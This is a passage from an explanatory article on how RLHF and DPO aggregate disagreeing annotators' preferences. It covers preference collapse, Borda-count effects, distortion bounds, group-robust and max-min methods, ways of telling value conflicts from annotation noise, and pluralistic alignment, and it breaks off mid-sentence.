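A 70% prediction means a reward gap of log(7/3), so the last factor is (7/3) to the power 1/β. If the starting model is equally likely to write either answer, training aims for these odds:

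| β | Odds of A against B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 69 to 1 | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | About 4,800 to 1 | 99.98% |

The model reproduces the annotators' split only when the penalty weight β is 1. DPO has the same solution, so at β = 0.1 a DPO model whose implicit rewards exactly predict the 70% preference for A would also write A 4,800 times as often as B. The focal loss shrinks the reward gap between A and B to 0.32, but at the same β the odds are still about 25 to 1. With no penalty, the model writes only the majority's answer, even if the majority is just 51%.

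### Preference collapse and a proposed cure

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for cases where optimisation almost erases a minority preference. They trace it to the starting model, which can cause it even at β = 1. Suppose the starting model writes the refusal 99 times as often as the explanation, while the reward favours the explanation by 7 to 3. Multiplying these odds gives the explanation a share of only 2.3% after optimisation, so collapse can also suppress the response that most annotators prefer.

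Lopsided starting odds were common. When the researchers generated two answers to the same prompt, the starting model usually gave one of them nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may be part of the reason, because a text's probability is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its words and word fragments, so it shrinks quickly as the text grows.

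Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the penalty for leaving the starting model with a bonus for variety:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(y) - \log \pi(y)\bigr]$$

The best solution makes each answer's probability proportional to e^r, which gives A and B odds of 7 to 3 whatever odds the starting model gave them. The method produced near-gibberish when applied directly to a small model, OPT-1.3B. Almost all possible strings of words are meaningless, and the reward model hasn't learned to score them reliably. Xiao and colleagues therefore give the variety bonus only to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model, and keep the ordinary penalty for the rest.

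At β = 1, this version reduced the average KL divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The remaining mismatch is large. On the phone pair, a model that always gave the less popular answer would have a divergence of only 1.20.

The method also matches individual texts rather than kinds of answer. If there were 100 natural ways to word the explanation and 10 to word the refusal, and each wording had the same reward as its answer did before, the model would explain 23 times as often as it refused. The method can also represent people's disagreements no better than the reward model does.

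### What pooled labels add up to

It is less obvious whose view the reward represents when there are more than two possible answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when labels depend on something missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. It proves that a Bradley-Terry reward model in this case ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a model that can give each answer any score.

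Suppose the parent could also get answer C, which explains how to set up monitoring that the child knows about. Ten annotators fall into three groups:

| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A (read the messages secretly) | C | B |
| 1 | C (monitor openly) | A | B |
| 3 | C (monitor openly) | B (decline) | A |

Seven of the ten still prefer A to B, and six prefer A to C, so A wins both of its comparisons, with an average of 65% of the votes. But C gets 40% of the votes against A and all of them against B, an average of 70%, so the reward model ranks C first. If developers left B out of the comparisons, A would come first.

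The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the six who favour A pretended to like C least, C's score would fall to 0.40 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators who understand this have a reason to misreport their preferences.

Borda count ignores how much people care. In the paper's hypothetical case, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on customer feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the assistant learns to mention the grants less. If the information were worth 10 points to one student in five and made each of the others 1 point worse off, including it would raise average welfare by 1.2 points, yet 80% of the labels would be against it. The researchers prove that if everyone always picks the answer they value more, no method that uses only those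 choices can always rank answers by their average value.

### How much welfare can comparisons lose?

People's choices are usually less consistent than that, and the inconsistency carries information. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person values every answer between 0 and 1, and chooses x over y with probability σ(c(u_x − u_y)). Here u is the value to that person and c sets how reliably choices follow values. (The paper writes c as β, but it is unrelated to the penalty.)

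If the seven who prefer A value it at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the other three value A at 0 and B at 1, the average value is 0.42 for A and 0.65 for B. When c is 5, the seven choose A only 62% of the time because they prefer it only slightly, and the three almost never choose it. A then gets 44% of the labels, so B wins. When c is 50, nearly everyone chooses the option they value more, A gets 70% of the labels, and a model that writes A loses about a third of the achievable welfare.

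Gölz and colleagues measure this loss by distortion, the highest achievable average value divided by the average value of what the trained model writes, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect. If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{c}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-c}}{1-e^{-c}}$$

which is about 2.5 when c is 5. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in head-to-head comparisons, reaches this limit. RLHF and DPO can do about twice as badly for large c, even without a penalty for leaving the starting model. With the penalty, their distortion can grow exponentially in c, and it has no upper limit under some ways of choosing which answers to compare.

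These are worst cases, and a typical population may lose much less. A good guarantee about the average does not protect a particular minority. In the three-group example, unpenalised Nash learning would produce A every time because a majority prefers A to each alternative, even though three annotators rank it last.

### Weighting groups instead of pairs

A developer who wants to protect the three can base the weights on who gave a label instead of how hard the pair is. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train for the group that the model currently serves worst:

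$$\min_\pi \; \max_{\alpha} \; \sum_{g} \alpha_g\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi; D_g), \qquad \alpha_g \ge 0,\quad \sum_g \alpha_g = 1$$

D_g is the set of preference pairs from group g and α_g is the group's weight. The inner maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest average loss. In practice the weights move gradually. After each pair, the algorithm raises the weight of the group it came from, by more if the loss was high, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and takes a DPO step. (The method's abbreviation, GRPO, is also that of the unrelated reinforcement-learning method that Pikus and colleagues studied.)

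Suppose the seven and the three are separate groups, and the model is given only the parent's request. The groups' losses are −log p and −log(1 − p), and the larger loss is minimised at p = 0.5. Weighting by group therefore changes the training target from 0.7 to 0.5, whereas weighting the whole pair leaves it at 0.7. Each dissenting label counts 7/3 times as much as a majority one. At that target the reward gap is zero, so the model keeps its starting odds whatever the value of β. The target would also be 0.5 if the minority were one person in a thousand.

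Ramesh and colleagues avoid this conflict by naming the group in the prompt, so the model can learn a different answer for each one. They trained Google's small Gemma-2B model on survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with prompts asking for the opinion of people in a given country. Compared with plain IPO, the robust version lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-served country, and narrowed the differences between countries. This is evidence that the method spreads learning more evenly, but the experiment doesn't test what happens when two groups need the same model to give one answer.

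### A reward for each group

*MaxMin-RLHF* keeps the groups' rewards separate. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, first show how badly a single reward model can serve a minority. They had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different tastes and varied the groups' relative sizes:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
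| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A minority of one third was already enough for the reward model to predict that group's choices no better than a coin toss.

The method doesn't require labels showing which group each annotator belongs to. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats the last two steps. It then trains the language model to maximise the lowest average reward that any group receives, with the usual penalty.

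For the phone request, suppose one group scores A at 9, C at 6 and B at 2, and the other scores A at 2, C at 6 and B at 9. If seven of the ten people are in the first group, A has the highest average, at 6.9. The max-min rule picks C, which gives both groups 6. If both groups scored C at only 5, the rule would instead have the model write A half the time and B half the time, giving each group an average of 5.5.

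In the main experiments, the clustering put every simulated annotator in the right group after four rounds. Across six groups, win rates against the starting model were 0.8 to 8 percentage points higher than with a single reward model trained on equal numbers from both groups. Five of the six gains were under three points, and the test had only 50 prompts, so most of the gains could be due to chance. In a smaller experiment, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and the method satisfied both. Those preferences are compatible, unlike wanting an assistant to explain how to read the messages and wanting it to decline.

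The max-min rule also requires scores that mean the same thing for every group. Comparisons don't provide them, because they determine only the gaps between rewards. Adding ten points to all of one group's rewards would preserve those gaps but make the group look well off, and the rule would no longer prioritise it. A developer has to choose a common scale, and that choice helps determine which group counts as worst served.

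### A reward for each person

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) models each annotator individually and applies this method to deciding whether online comments are toxic. The person building the classifier specifies the make-up of a jury, for example six men and six women divided equally among four ethnic groups. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the comment, and combines the ratings. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up to reach a verdict.

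The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset would have supplied by default, and they changed 14% of the classifications. The model's average error in predicting individual jurors' ratings was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier trained on combined labels. Whoever designs a jury has to decide openly how many seats each group gets, but this doesn't automatically protect a minority, because seven jurors can still outvote three.

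A full reward model for every annotator would take too much data. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, builds each person's reward from a few shared parts:

$$R_n(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{n,k}\, V_k(y)$$

The functions V are the same for everyone, and only the weights w differ. One function might respond to caution and another to detail, though they aren't guaranteed to have such clear meanings. Adding a person requires only K new weights, and Freedman cites work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate them. For each request, the language model proposes several answers, a jury of these personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.

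Freedman tried this only with simulated annotators and found that the voting rule could substantially change the outcome. It also does so in the three-group example, where Borda count selects C but instant-runoff voting selects A because six of the ten rank it first. Freedman prefers instant-runoff because adding a near-copy of an answer doesn't change the result, and language models often produce near-copies.

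### Choosing the groups

All of these methods depend on someone's choice of groups or jurors. Countries and genders are easy to record, but people disagree about the phone request because they weigh a parent's responsibility against a child's privacy differently, and both views exist in every country. Clustering annotators by their choices avoids relying on demographics, but it would tend to find whatever divides the labels most. Zhang and colleagues found that the most common source of disagreement was length, so a max-min method applied to these clusters might protect people who prefer short answers.

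People also belong to several groups at once. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one model that sees all of a user's group memberships and matches the best possible distortion limit within every named group. Adding groups requires little extra data, but reaching the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of users takes about 100 times as many comparisons in total as reaching it for the whole population.

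Serving each user according to the groups they belong to works well when only the user is affected, as with a choice of coffee. For the phone request, it would give parents who favour monitoring the instructions they want. The three dissenters object on behalf of the child, who isn't the user, so refusing only the dissenters' own requests would not meet their objection.

### Disagreement and noise within a group

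Members of a group disagree with one another too. Ramesh and colleagues counted each country's most popular survey option as its preference, so an option that 40% of people chose could stand for the whole country. Jury learning handles this better because it samples individual annotators and shows how their predicted judgments differ within a group.

Worst-case weighting, like hard-example weighting, can also give too much weight to a group whose members disagree with each other. An evenly split group's loss stays high, so the group keeps getting extra weight even after the model has learned all it can from it. Careless labelling has the same effect. If a group's members agree but 20% of their recorded labels are wrong, the group's loss can't fall below 0.50, and training will give it more weight than a smaller group whose views were recorded carefully.

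Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst case can be too conservative, and suggest mixing it with the ordinary average. Brodkey and colleagues instead compare each group with the best result it could have, so a group doesn't look badly served merely because its members can't all be satisfied. In their test on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. But their guarantee for a group approaches perfection only when its members largely share a favourite answer.

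### Views that should not be protected

Protecting whichever group is worst off gives every group the same claim to protection, whatever it wants. If 1% of annotators preferred answers that help someone track a former partner, and formed their own group, the worst-group target for such a request would be 0.5. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A developer can set limits first and protect minorities within them, but needs some basis for choosing those limits.

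Protection could come from what everyone in a divided crowd agrees on. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, assume that each person's reward is the sum of a personal part and a shared part that heavily penalises unsafe actions. They prove that if the penalty is large enough, a single reward model trained on unlimited pooled labels will rank every safe course of action above every unsafe one. But the model will also learn the personal goals of whoever supplied the most data.

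Their method therefore infers a hidden type for each annotator and learns a behaviour to suit each type. For a new task, a second model can only choose among these behaviours, all of which avoid what the crowd considers unsafe. In six simulated control tasks, such as running without exceeding a speed limit, safety violations fell to 2% or 3% of their level when the system pursued only the task. The method kept over 90% of the reward earned by a system that knew the true safety rule. The results barely changed when one type of annotator supplied ten times as much data as the others.

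A small language test used one question, three kinds of answer and two simulated users, who ranked the answers differently but both rejected harmful versions. The method cut the measured rate of harmful choices from 0.24 to zero, but the task score also fell, from 0.95 to 0.75. Randomly reversing some labels in the control tasks weakened the safety gains.

These simulated crowds were designed to agree on what was unsafe. Real annotators may also agree that tracking a former partner is unsafe, so the method could help set a limit there. But they disagree about whether the parent in the other request would harm the child by reading the messages, so their labels contain no shared rule on that point for any method to recover.

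## Can a conflict of values be told apart from an error?

Developers need to know why a minority of annotators disagreed before they can sensibly decide whether to protect or correct the minority's labels. The disagreement alone is poor evidence of its cause. Gruber and colleagues describe how researchers can reason in a circle, taking disagreement as a sign that a question is subjective and then using its subjectivity to explain the disagreement. Avoiding this requires other information, such as whether annotators give the same answer a week later and whether they stand by their reasons.

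### Why a consistent dissenter looks unreliable

The classic method, which Dawid and Skene set out in 1979 in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, uses only the labels. In outline, it first takes the majority label on each item as correct and rates each annotator by how often they match it. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to annotators with high ratings, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. This works well for finding careless annotators if every item has a true label.

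Suppose the ten annotators judge 200 pairs, half about arithmetic and half about parents who want to read a teenager's messages. All ten are equally careful, and each clicks the wrong answer 10% of the time. On the privacy pairs, seven always mean to choose the answer that helps and three the refusal. The seven match the estimated labels on about 90% of all pairs. The three match them on 90% of the arithmetic pairs but only 10% of the privacy pairs, so they match 50% overall and get the same rating as someone who clicked at random.

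In a simple version of the model, with one reliability rating a for each annotator, a vote has a weight of log(a/(1 − a)), which is 2.2 at 90% and zero at 50%. On the pair about the sixteen-year-old's phone, the seven annotators who chose answer A are rated 90% and the three who chose B are rated 50%. Each vote for A multiplies the odds by nine, and the votes for B have no effect. If both answers start out equally likely, the odds that A is the true answer become 9⁷ to 1, or about 4.8 million to 1. The three dissenters' votes also get no weight on arithmetic, where they are as good as anyone. Dawid and Skene's full model allows a different error rate for each true label, but it still assumes that each item has only one true label.

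*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) measured this effect with 150 simulated annotators, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority that held the opposite view on some items. As more items became divisive, the Dawid–Skene model and four other standard methods recovered fewer of the minority's labels while staying accurate for the majority. For MACE, a later model of the same type, the correlation between annotators' estimated and true competence was only 0.58. A developer who relied on such estimates could mistake good annotators who disagreed with the majority for poor ones.

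### Four kinds of response

Some labels don't reflect any preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research to argue that developers should check for this before asking how to combine people's answers. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated, which suggested that many had no settled opinion. Such people often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

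Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four kinds and propose a different rule for each:

| Response | What is behind it | Handling rule |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment put together on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
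| Measurement artifact | A fault in the measurement, such as a misread task | Fix the question or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | Real values or tastes, which may not be fully settled | Train on it, using methods that allow for different views |

Only a split between genuine preferences can be a value conflict.

The researchers looked for the four kinds in real data, starting with PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of AI answers in conversations. They found 44 cases in which an annotator gave different scores to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average difference was 35 points. They classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

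One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same polite reply to "Hello", and the researchers couldn't think of a preference that would explain this. Another gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference, because the answer can seem balanced or evasive depending on what the annotator has in mind. A single annotator gave 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the user's message, probably because they hadn't read it properly the first time.

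These figures don't show how common each kind is in preference data, because the sample contains only inconsistent ratings. The researchers also classified cases partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which helps explain why all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes. Only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values. Some of the changes in ratings may also have been reasonable, since people rated the answers as part of longer conversations that could have differed.

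The paper's broader finding, that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of similar prompts, is weaker evidence. The researchers matched cases by prompt, but an annotator can score different answers to the same prompt differently without being inconsistent. Of the 135 inconsistent pairs with identical prompts, only 65 also had identical answers.

### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

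The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), for which 100 US annotators rated the harmfulness of English-language prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent except in wording. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. For two versions of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the average ratings were 80 and 65, and one annotator gave them 100 and 0. In four other pairs, one prompt was worse by the researchers' criteria, for example because it asked for a more graphic story about cruelty to a cat. Annotators rated the worse prompt at least 15 points less harmful in 7.9% of cases. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, so some of these differences may be debatable.

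The paper reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by about 13 points, but both numbers overstate the effect. The 13 points are the difference between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

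The researchers simulated verdicts by majority vote among five annotators. Drawing the five from only the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing from only the less consistent half flipped 11 (7%). The reported 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two. Still, 11% is large for a change that depends only on which annotators the developer keeps.

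It is less clear that the people in the less consistent half were inconsistent. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random sets of the same person's ratings. They didn't compare repeated ratings of the same prompt. But prompts on one theme can differ in severity. An annotator who gives 5 to a question about how schools store grades and 95 to a request for a named pupil's records varies a lot within the privacy theme, for a good reason. That annotator would also have a lower average than someone who rates everything about pupils' records as harmful, which could partly explain why the "inconsistent" annotators were more permissive. If so, removing them would erase one side of a real disagreement, as can happen when developers drop the labels with the highest loss.

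### Why neither kind of reweighting fits

The case against reweighting by disagreement doesn't depend on the exact figures. Giving contested pairs more weight amplifies any answers among them that don't reflect a preference. Giving them less weight limits the harm from random answers but also discounts genuine preferences that developers should keep under the rules above. Neither strategy helps when a question's wording pushes everyone's answers in the same direction, because those pairs look uncontested. The four rules depend mostly on whether each person has a stable view, which disagreement between people doesn't measure.

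Ghafouri and colleagues do suggest weighting the loss on each annotator's labels by a score for that person's consistency. Because these weights can differ between annotators of the same pair, they also change the training target. Suppose four of the seven who preferred answer A kept changing their minds and got half weight, while the other three and all three dissenters were steady. The votes would then count as five for A and three for B, so the target would fall from 0.70 to 0.63. The new target might be a better estimate of settled opinion, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown whether such weights improve a reward model.

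### Asking the same people again

Repeating a question is the most direct test of whether someone has a stable view. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes a study in which participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. They answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order of presentation changing. The study addresses the concern that most surveys of moral views ask each person only once, so an AI system trained on the answers may be learning from a passing mood.

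Repeating one pair reveals little about an annotator, because someone who clicks at random will match their first answer half the time. Over 20 repeated pairs, a random clicker matches on about 10, while an annotator with firm views who slips 10% of the time matches on about 16. Requiring at least 14 matches would wrongly accept about 6% of random clickers and wrongly reject about 5% of the steady annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly advise repeating at least 15 to 20 items per person, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't just remember their answers.

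Developers can also ask the question in another format. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. The same two students judged each pair in two formats, at different times. In one format, they scored each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better answer and marked how much better it was. The researchers called an item ambiguous if the two students were at least three points apart.

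About 10% of the items were ambiguous in the first format and 13% in the second, but they were mostly different items. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25 on a scale where 1 means identical, and the correlation between the amounts of disagreement in the two formats was 0.2. When small language models labelled the same data, the overlap between the items that divided the models and those that divided people was below 0.07. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every format and for every set of annotators.

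The two formats measure slightly different things. A strict annotator and a lenient one can score an answer three points apart and still agree that it is better than the other answer. With only two annotators per pair, the study also can't show how a larger population would split. But two people who disagreed firmly over values would probably disagree in both formats. The low overlap suggests that many strong disagreements in preference data aren't firm disagreements over values, and that developers should try a second format before treating a split as a value conflict.

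### Asking for reasons

Repeated answers can show that a view is stable but not what it is based on. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) therefore asked annotators for reasons in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a sentence explaining each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation.

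In one item, the first sentence said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second said that they could cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text gave a price in cents. The annotator later rejected this explanation, presumably after noticing that the text gives only a minimum price. Two of the other three annotators still accepted it. Under the researchers' rule, the label was an error, although a majority vote among the other annotators would have kept it.

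Annotators rejected 11% of their own explanations. Removing these raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Instead keeping only the explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. Even then, the items had an average of 1.28 different labels each, so some of the variation wasn't error. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) reports that annotators who use the same type of reasoning are very likely to give the same label, which suggests that differences in reasoning can explain many of the remaining disagreements.

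Software was much worse at finding the errors. About 15% of the labels were errors, so a random selection of 100 would contain about 15. The 100 labels that looked most suspicious during a model's training contained about 24. The 100 most suspicious according to GPT-4, which could read the explanations, contained 46, and the 100 most suspicious based on the other annotators' judgments contained 47. Newer models may do better than GPT-4. The poor result for training behaviour matters more here, because many noise-robust methods use training behaviour to decide which labels to discount.

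The researchers tested the procedure only on sentence pairs, but it should suit value conflicts because the person who gave the label decides whether it was an error. A dissenter who wrote that a sixteen-year-old is entitled to private conversations could stand by the label, no matter how many others disagreed.

### Looking for patterns in the disagreement

A developer who can't ask annotators again can still look for patterns in the existing labels. Ivey and colleagues designed NUTMEG to keep disagreements that follow group lines and remove the rest as noise. It resembles MACE but estimates a separate true label for each group that the developer specifies. In the simulations, the correlation between annotators' estimated and true competence rose from 0.58 to 0.81. Five labels per item were enough to recover 92% of the minority's views when it made up 30% of annotators, but more than 15 were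 needed when it made up 10%.

With real ratings, grouping annotators by age, gender, race or education helped a model predict judgments of politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues found that most of the offensiveness examples were highly subjective. Some annotators might object to an encouraging remark because it contained a swear word. *Who and What?* (2026) similarly finds that much variation may come from how individuals react to particular items, and that an annotator's background or the item alone explains less. NUTMEG also assumes that everyone in a group would give the same label if they tried. If the three who preferred the refusal included people from every age group, it could treat each of them as a source of noise.

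The framework from Chew and colleagues doesn't require the developer to choose groups. It divides variation in labels among the difficulty of the item, the annotator's general tendencies, passing conditions such as tiredness, and stable differences in how people interpret an item. They applied it to the VariErr data, including a model of when one annotator accepts another's label:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = \alpha + \text{labeller}_i + \text{judge}_k + \text{item}_j + \text{pair}_{ik}$$

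The last term measures whether two particular people tend to see things the same way, after accounting for how reliable one is and how strict the other is. Chew and colleagues propose treating large differences between items as a sign of one shared truth that is sometimes hard to see, and large differences between labellers and between pairs of people as a sign of several individual truths.

They conclude that the VariErr data fit individual truths better, but by their own rule the evidence is mixed. The variance was largest for how strict the judges were (1.16), followed by items (0.94), pairs of labeller and judge (0.23) and labellers (0.02). The 16 pairs include each annotator judging their own labels, so part of the variance between pairs could reflect people approving of their own work.

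The better evidence comes from comparing two definitions of error. When an error is defined as a departure from the consensus, the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items. This is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used the labels to identify ambiguous items. When an error is defined as a label that the annotator later rejects, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items, so people tended to stand by labels that others disputed. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) also finds that the same four people had stable habits, with one choosing "neither" most often and another choosing "contradiction" most often.

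Four annotators are too few to say much about people in general. Chew and colleagues also warn that a stable pattern doesn't prove there are several valid answers. Two annotators might agree because they use the same faulty shortcut, or are the only experts in the group.

### Testing the split over the phone

For the phone pair, the developer could ask all ten annotators for a reason, wait a few weeks, and then show them the request again in the original wording and in a second one. They would also judge a few similar requests. The results would point to different actions:

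| Result | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The three dissenters thought the phone belonged to an adult partner, and withdraw their labels | Annotation error | Correct those labels or remove them |
| Answers change from one round to the next, and few people can give a reason | Non-attitudes | Remove the unstable labels |
| Answers depend on whether the request mentions "reading messages" or "checking on safety" | Constructed preferences | Rewrite the question and collect new labels |
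| Some annotators judged how complete the answer was, and others whether it was good advice | Different readings of the criterion | Rewrite the instructions and collect new labels |
| People repeat their answers, stand by their reasons and apply them to similar requests | Value conflict | Keep all ten labels |

A second round would be quite informative even without the reasons. If all ten annotators were wavering, each with a 70% chance of choosing A each time, each would have a 58% chance of repeating their first answer, and the chance that all ten would do so is 0.4%. If they all did, the developer could be fairly confident that the split came from settled views, though those views could still be about style rather than values.

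Real results would probably be mixed. Suppose one dissenter had misread the request and now prefers A, while one of the seven who chose A changes answers every time and can't say why. Correcting the first label and removing the second leaves seven for A and two for B, so A's share rises from 0.70 to 0.78. The developer has to check both sides, because if only the dissenters have to defend their labels, mistakes among the majority stay in the data and the share drifts towards the majority's answer.

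### What the tests can't settle

Money and time are the most obvious limits on these checks. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Testing alternative wordings as well raises the overhead to 15–25%, and a thorough check, with interviews and a full second round for some items, adds 50% or more. Asking annotators for reasons takes even longer. The four VariErr annotators each spent about 41 hours on 500 items, or about 20 minutes of combined work per item. A developer with hundreds of thousands of pairs could check only a sample and would have to assume that the results hold for similar pairs.

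Annotators can change an answer even if they had an opinion and made no mistake. An annotator who prefers A may be persuaded by another's argument about a teenager's need for privacy. The VariErr rule could then count the earlier label as an error, because annotators saw everyone's explanations before judging their own. Others may change their answers because they notice that they are outnumbered, although hiding the names should reduce that pressure. Asking annotators why they changed their minds would help to separate these cases, as would having them repeat the judgment once before they see anyone else's reasons.

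Conversely, a consistent answer can rest on a mistake. An annotator may believe that it is illegal for parents to read a child's messages and so give the same answer every time. If the belief is false where the family lives, and the annotator would change the label on learning this, the label is an annotation error. Only the annotator's stated reason would reveal the error, and someone would then have to check the law.

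Consistency tests also miss people who understand the criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each annotator could be consistent, so a developer would need interviews or comparisons across many items to discover the difference. Rewriting the instructions can resolve the difference, but new instructions can also hide a value conflict by settling it in advance, as the guidelines for Skywork-Reward-V2 can.

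## What can a model be taught to do on a contested question besides picking a side?

If the ten annotators stand by their labels, the developer should keep all ten, but the assistant still has to reply to the parent. Giving the pair more or less weight doesn't add a third answer to the two being compared. Developers can also train a model to respond differently when people disagree. It could set out several views, adapt to the person asking, vary its answers the way the population's answers vary, or ask a question before answering.

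Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define the first three as forms of pluralism.

### Three forms of pluralism

A reply is Overton pluralistic if it includes every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. One way to find these answers is to survey people, group similar responses and set a minimum level of support. On the pair about the sixteen-year-old's phone, a 25% minimum would admit both answers, while a 35% minimum would admit only the one that helps.

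This form suits a parent who asks whether to read a child's messages, because one reply can present the cases for safety and privacy. But the parent in the example asked how to do it, and a reply that describes both views must still either include working instructions or leave them out. Including them overrides the three dissenters, since the parent can skip the paragraph on privacy, while leaving them out overrides the other seven. Explaining how to set up monitoring that the child knows about might satisfy both groups, but somebody has to think of that compromise, and either group could reject it.

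A steerable model reflects whatever perspective it is given, such as a value, a school of thought or the outlook of a group. It would help a parent who puts safety first and advise restraint to one who puts privacy first. Someone must decide which perspectives the model may adopt, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad ones can turn into stereotypes. The phone request also raises a problem for any method that serves each user separately, because the child isn't the user.

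Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would, so it would explain how to read the messages 70% of the time and decline 30%. This is useful for simulating a survey but odd for answering a request for help, because two parents in identical situations could get different replies by chance. A parent who got a refusal could also ask again. If each attempt is independent, 91% of parents would have the instructions within two attempts and 97% within three. Repeated requests can also produce rare answers. If 1% of people would help someone track a former partner and the model matched them, a user who asked 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting help. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a proportional model will sometimes give harmful answers, and suggest first restricting it to reasonable ones.

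### Training a model on survey results

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues knew of no training method designed to match a population's answers, but thought that survey data might work. Jo (2026) tried this in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, training a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,506 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, along with the share of respondents who chose each option. For example, when asked whether the government should spend more on education to improve life for future generations, 54% called it a top priority, 34% important but not a top priority, and 8% a lower priority, while 4% opposed it. The loss was cross-entropy against these shares, which extends the soft-label loss to more than two options.

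Jo measured how far the model's answers would have to move along each question's scale to match the respondents' answers, and compared training with temperature scaling, which only makes the model more or less confident:

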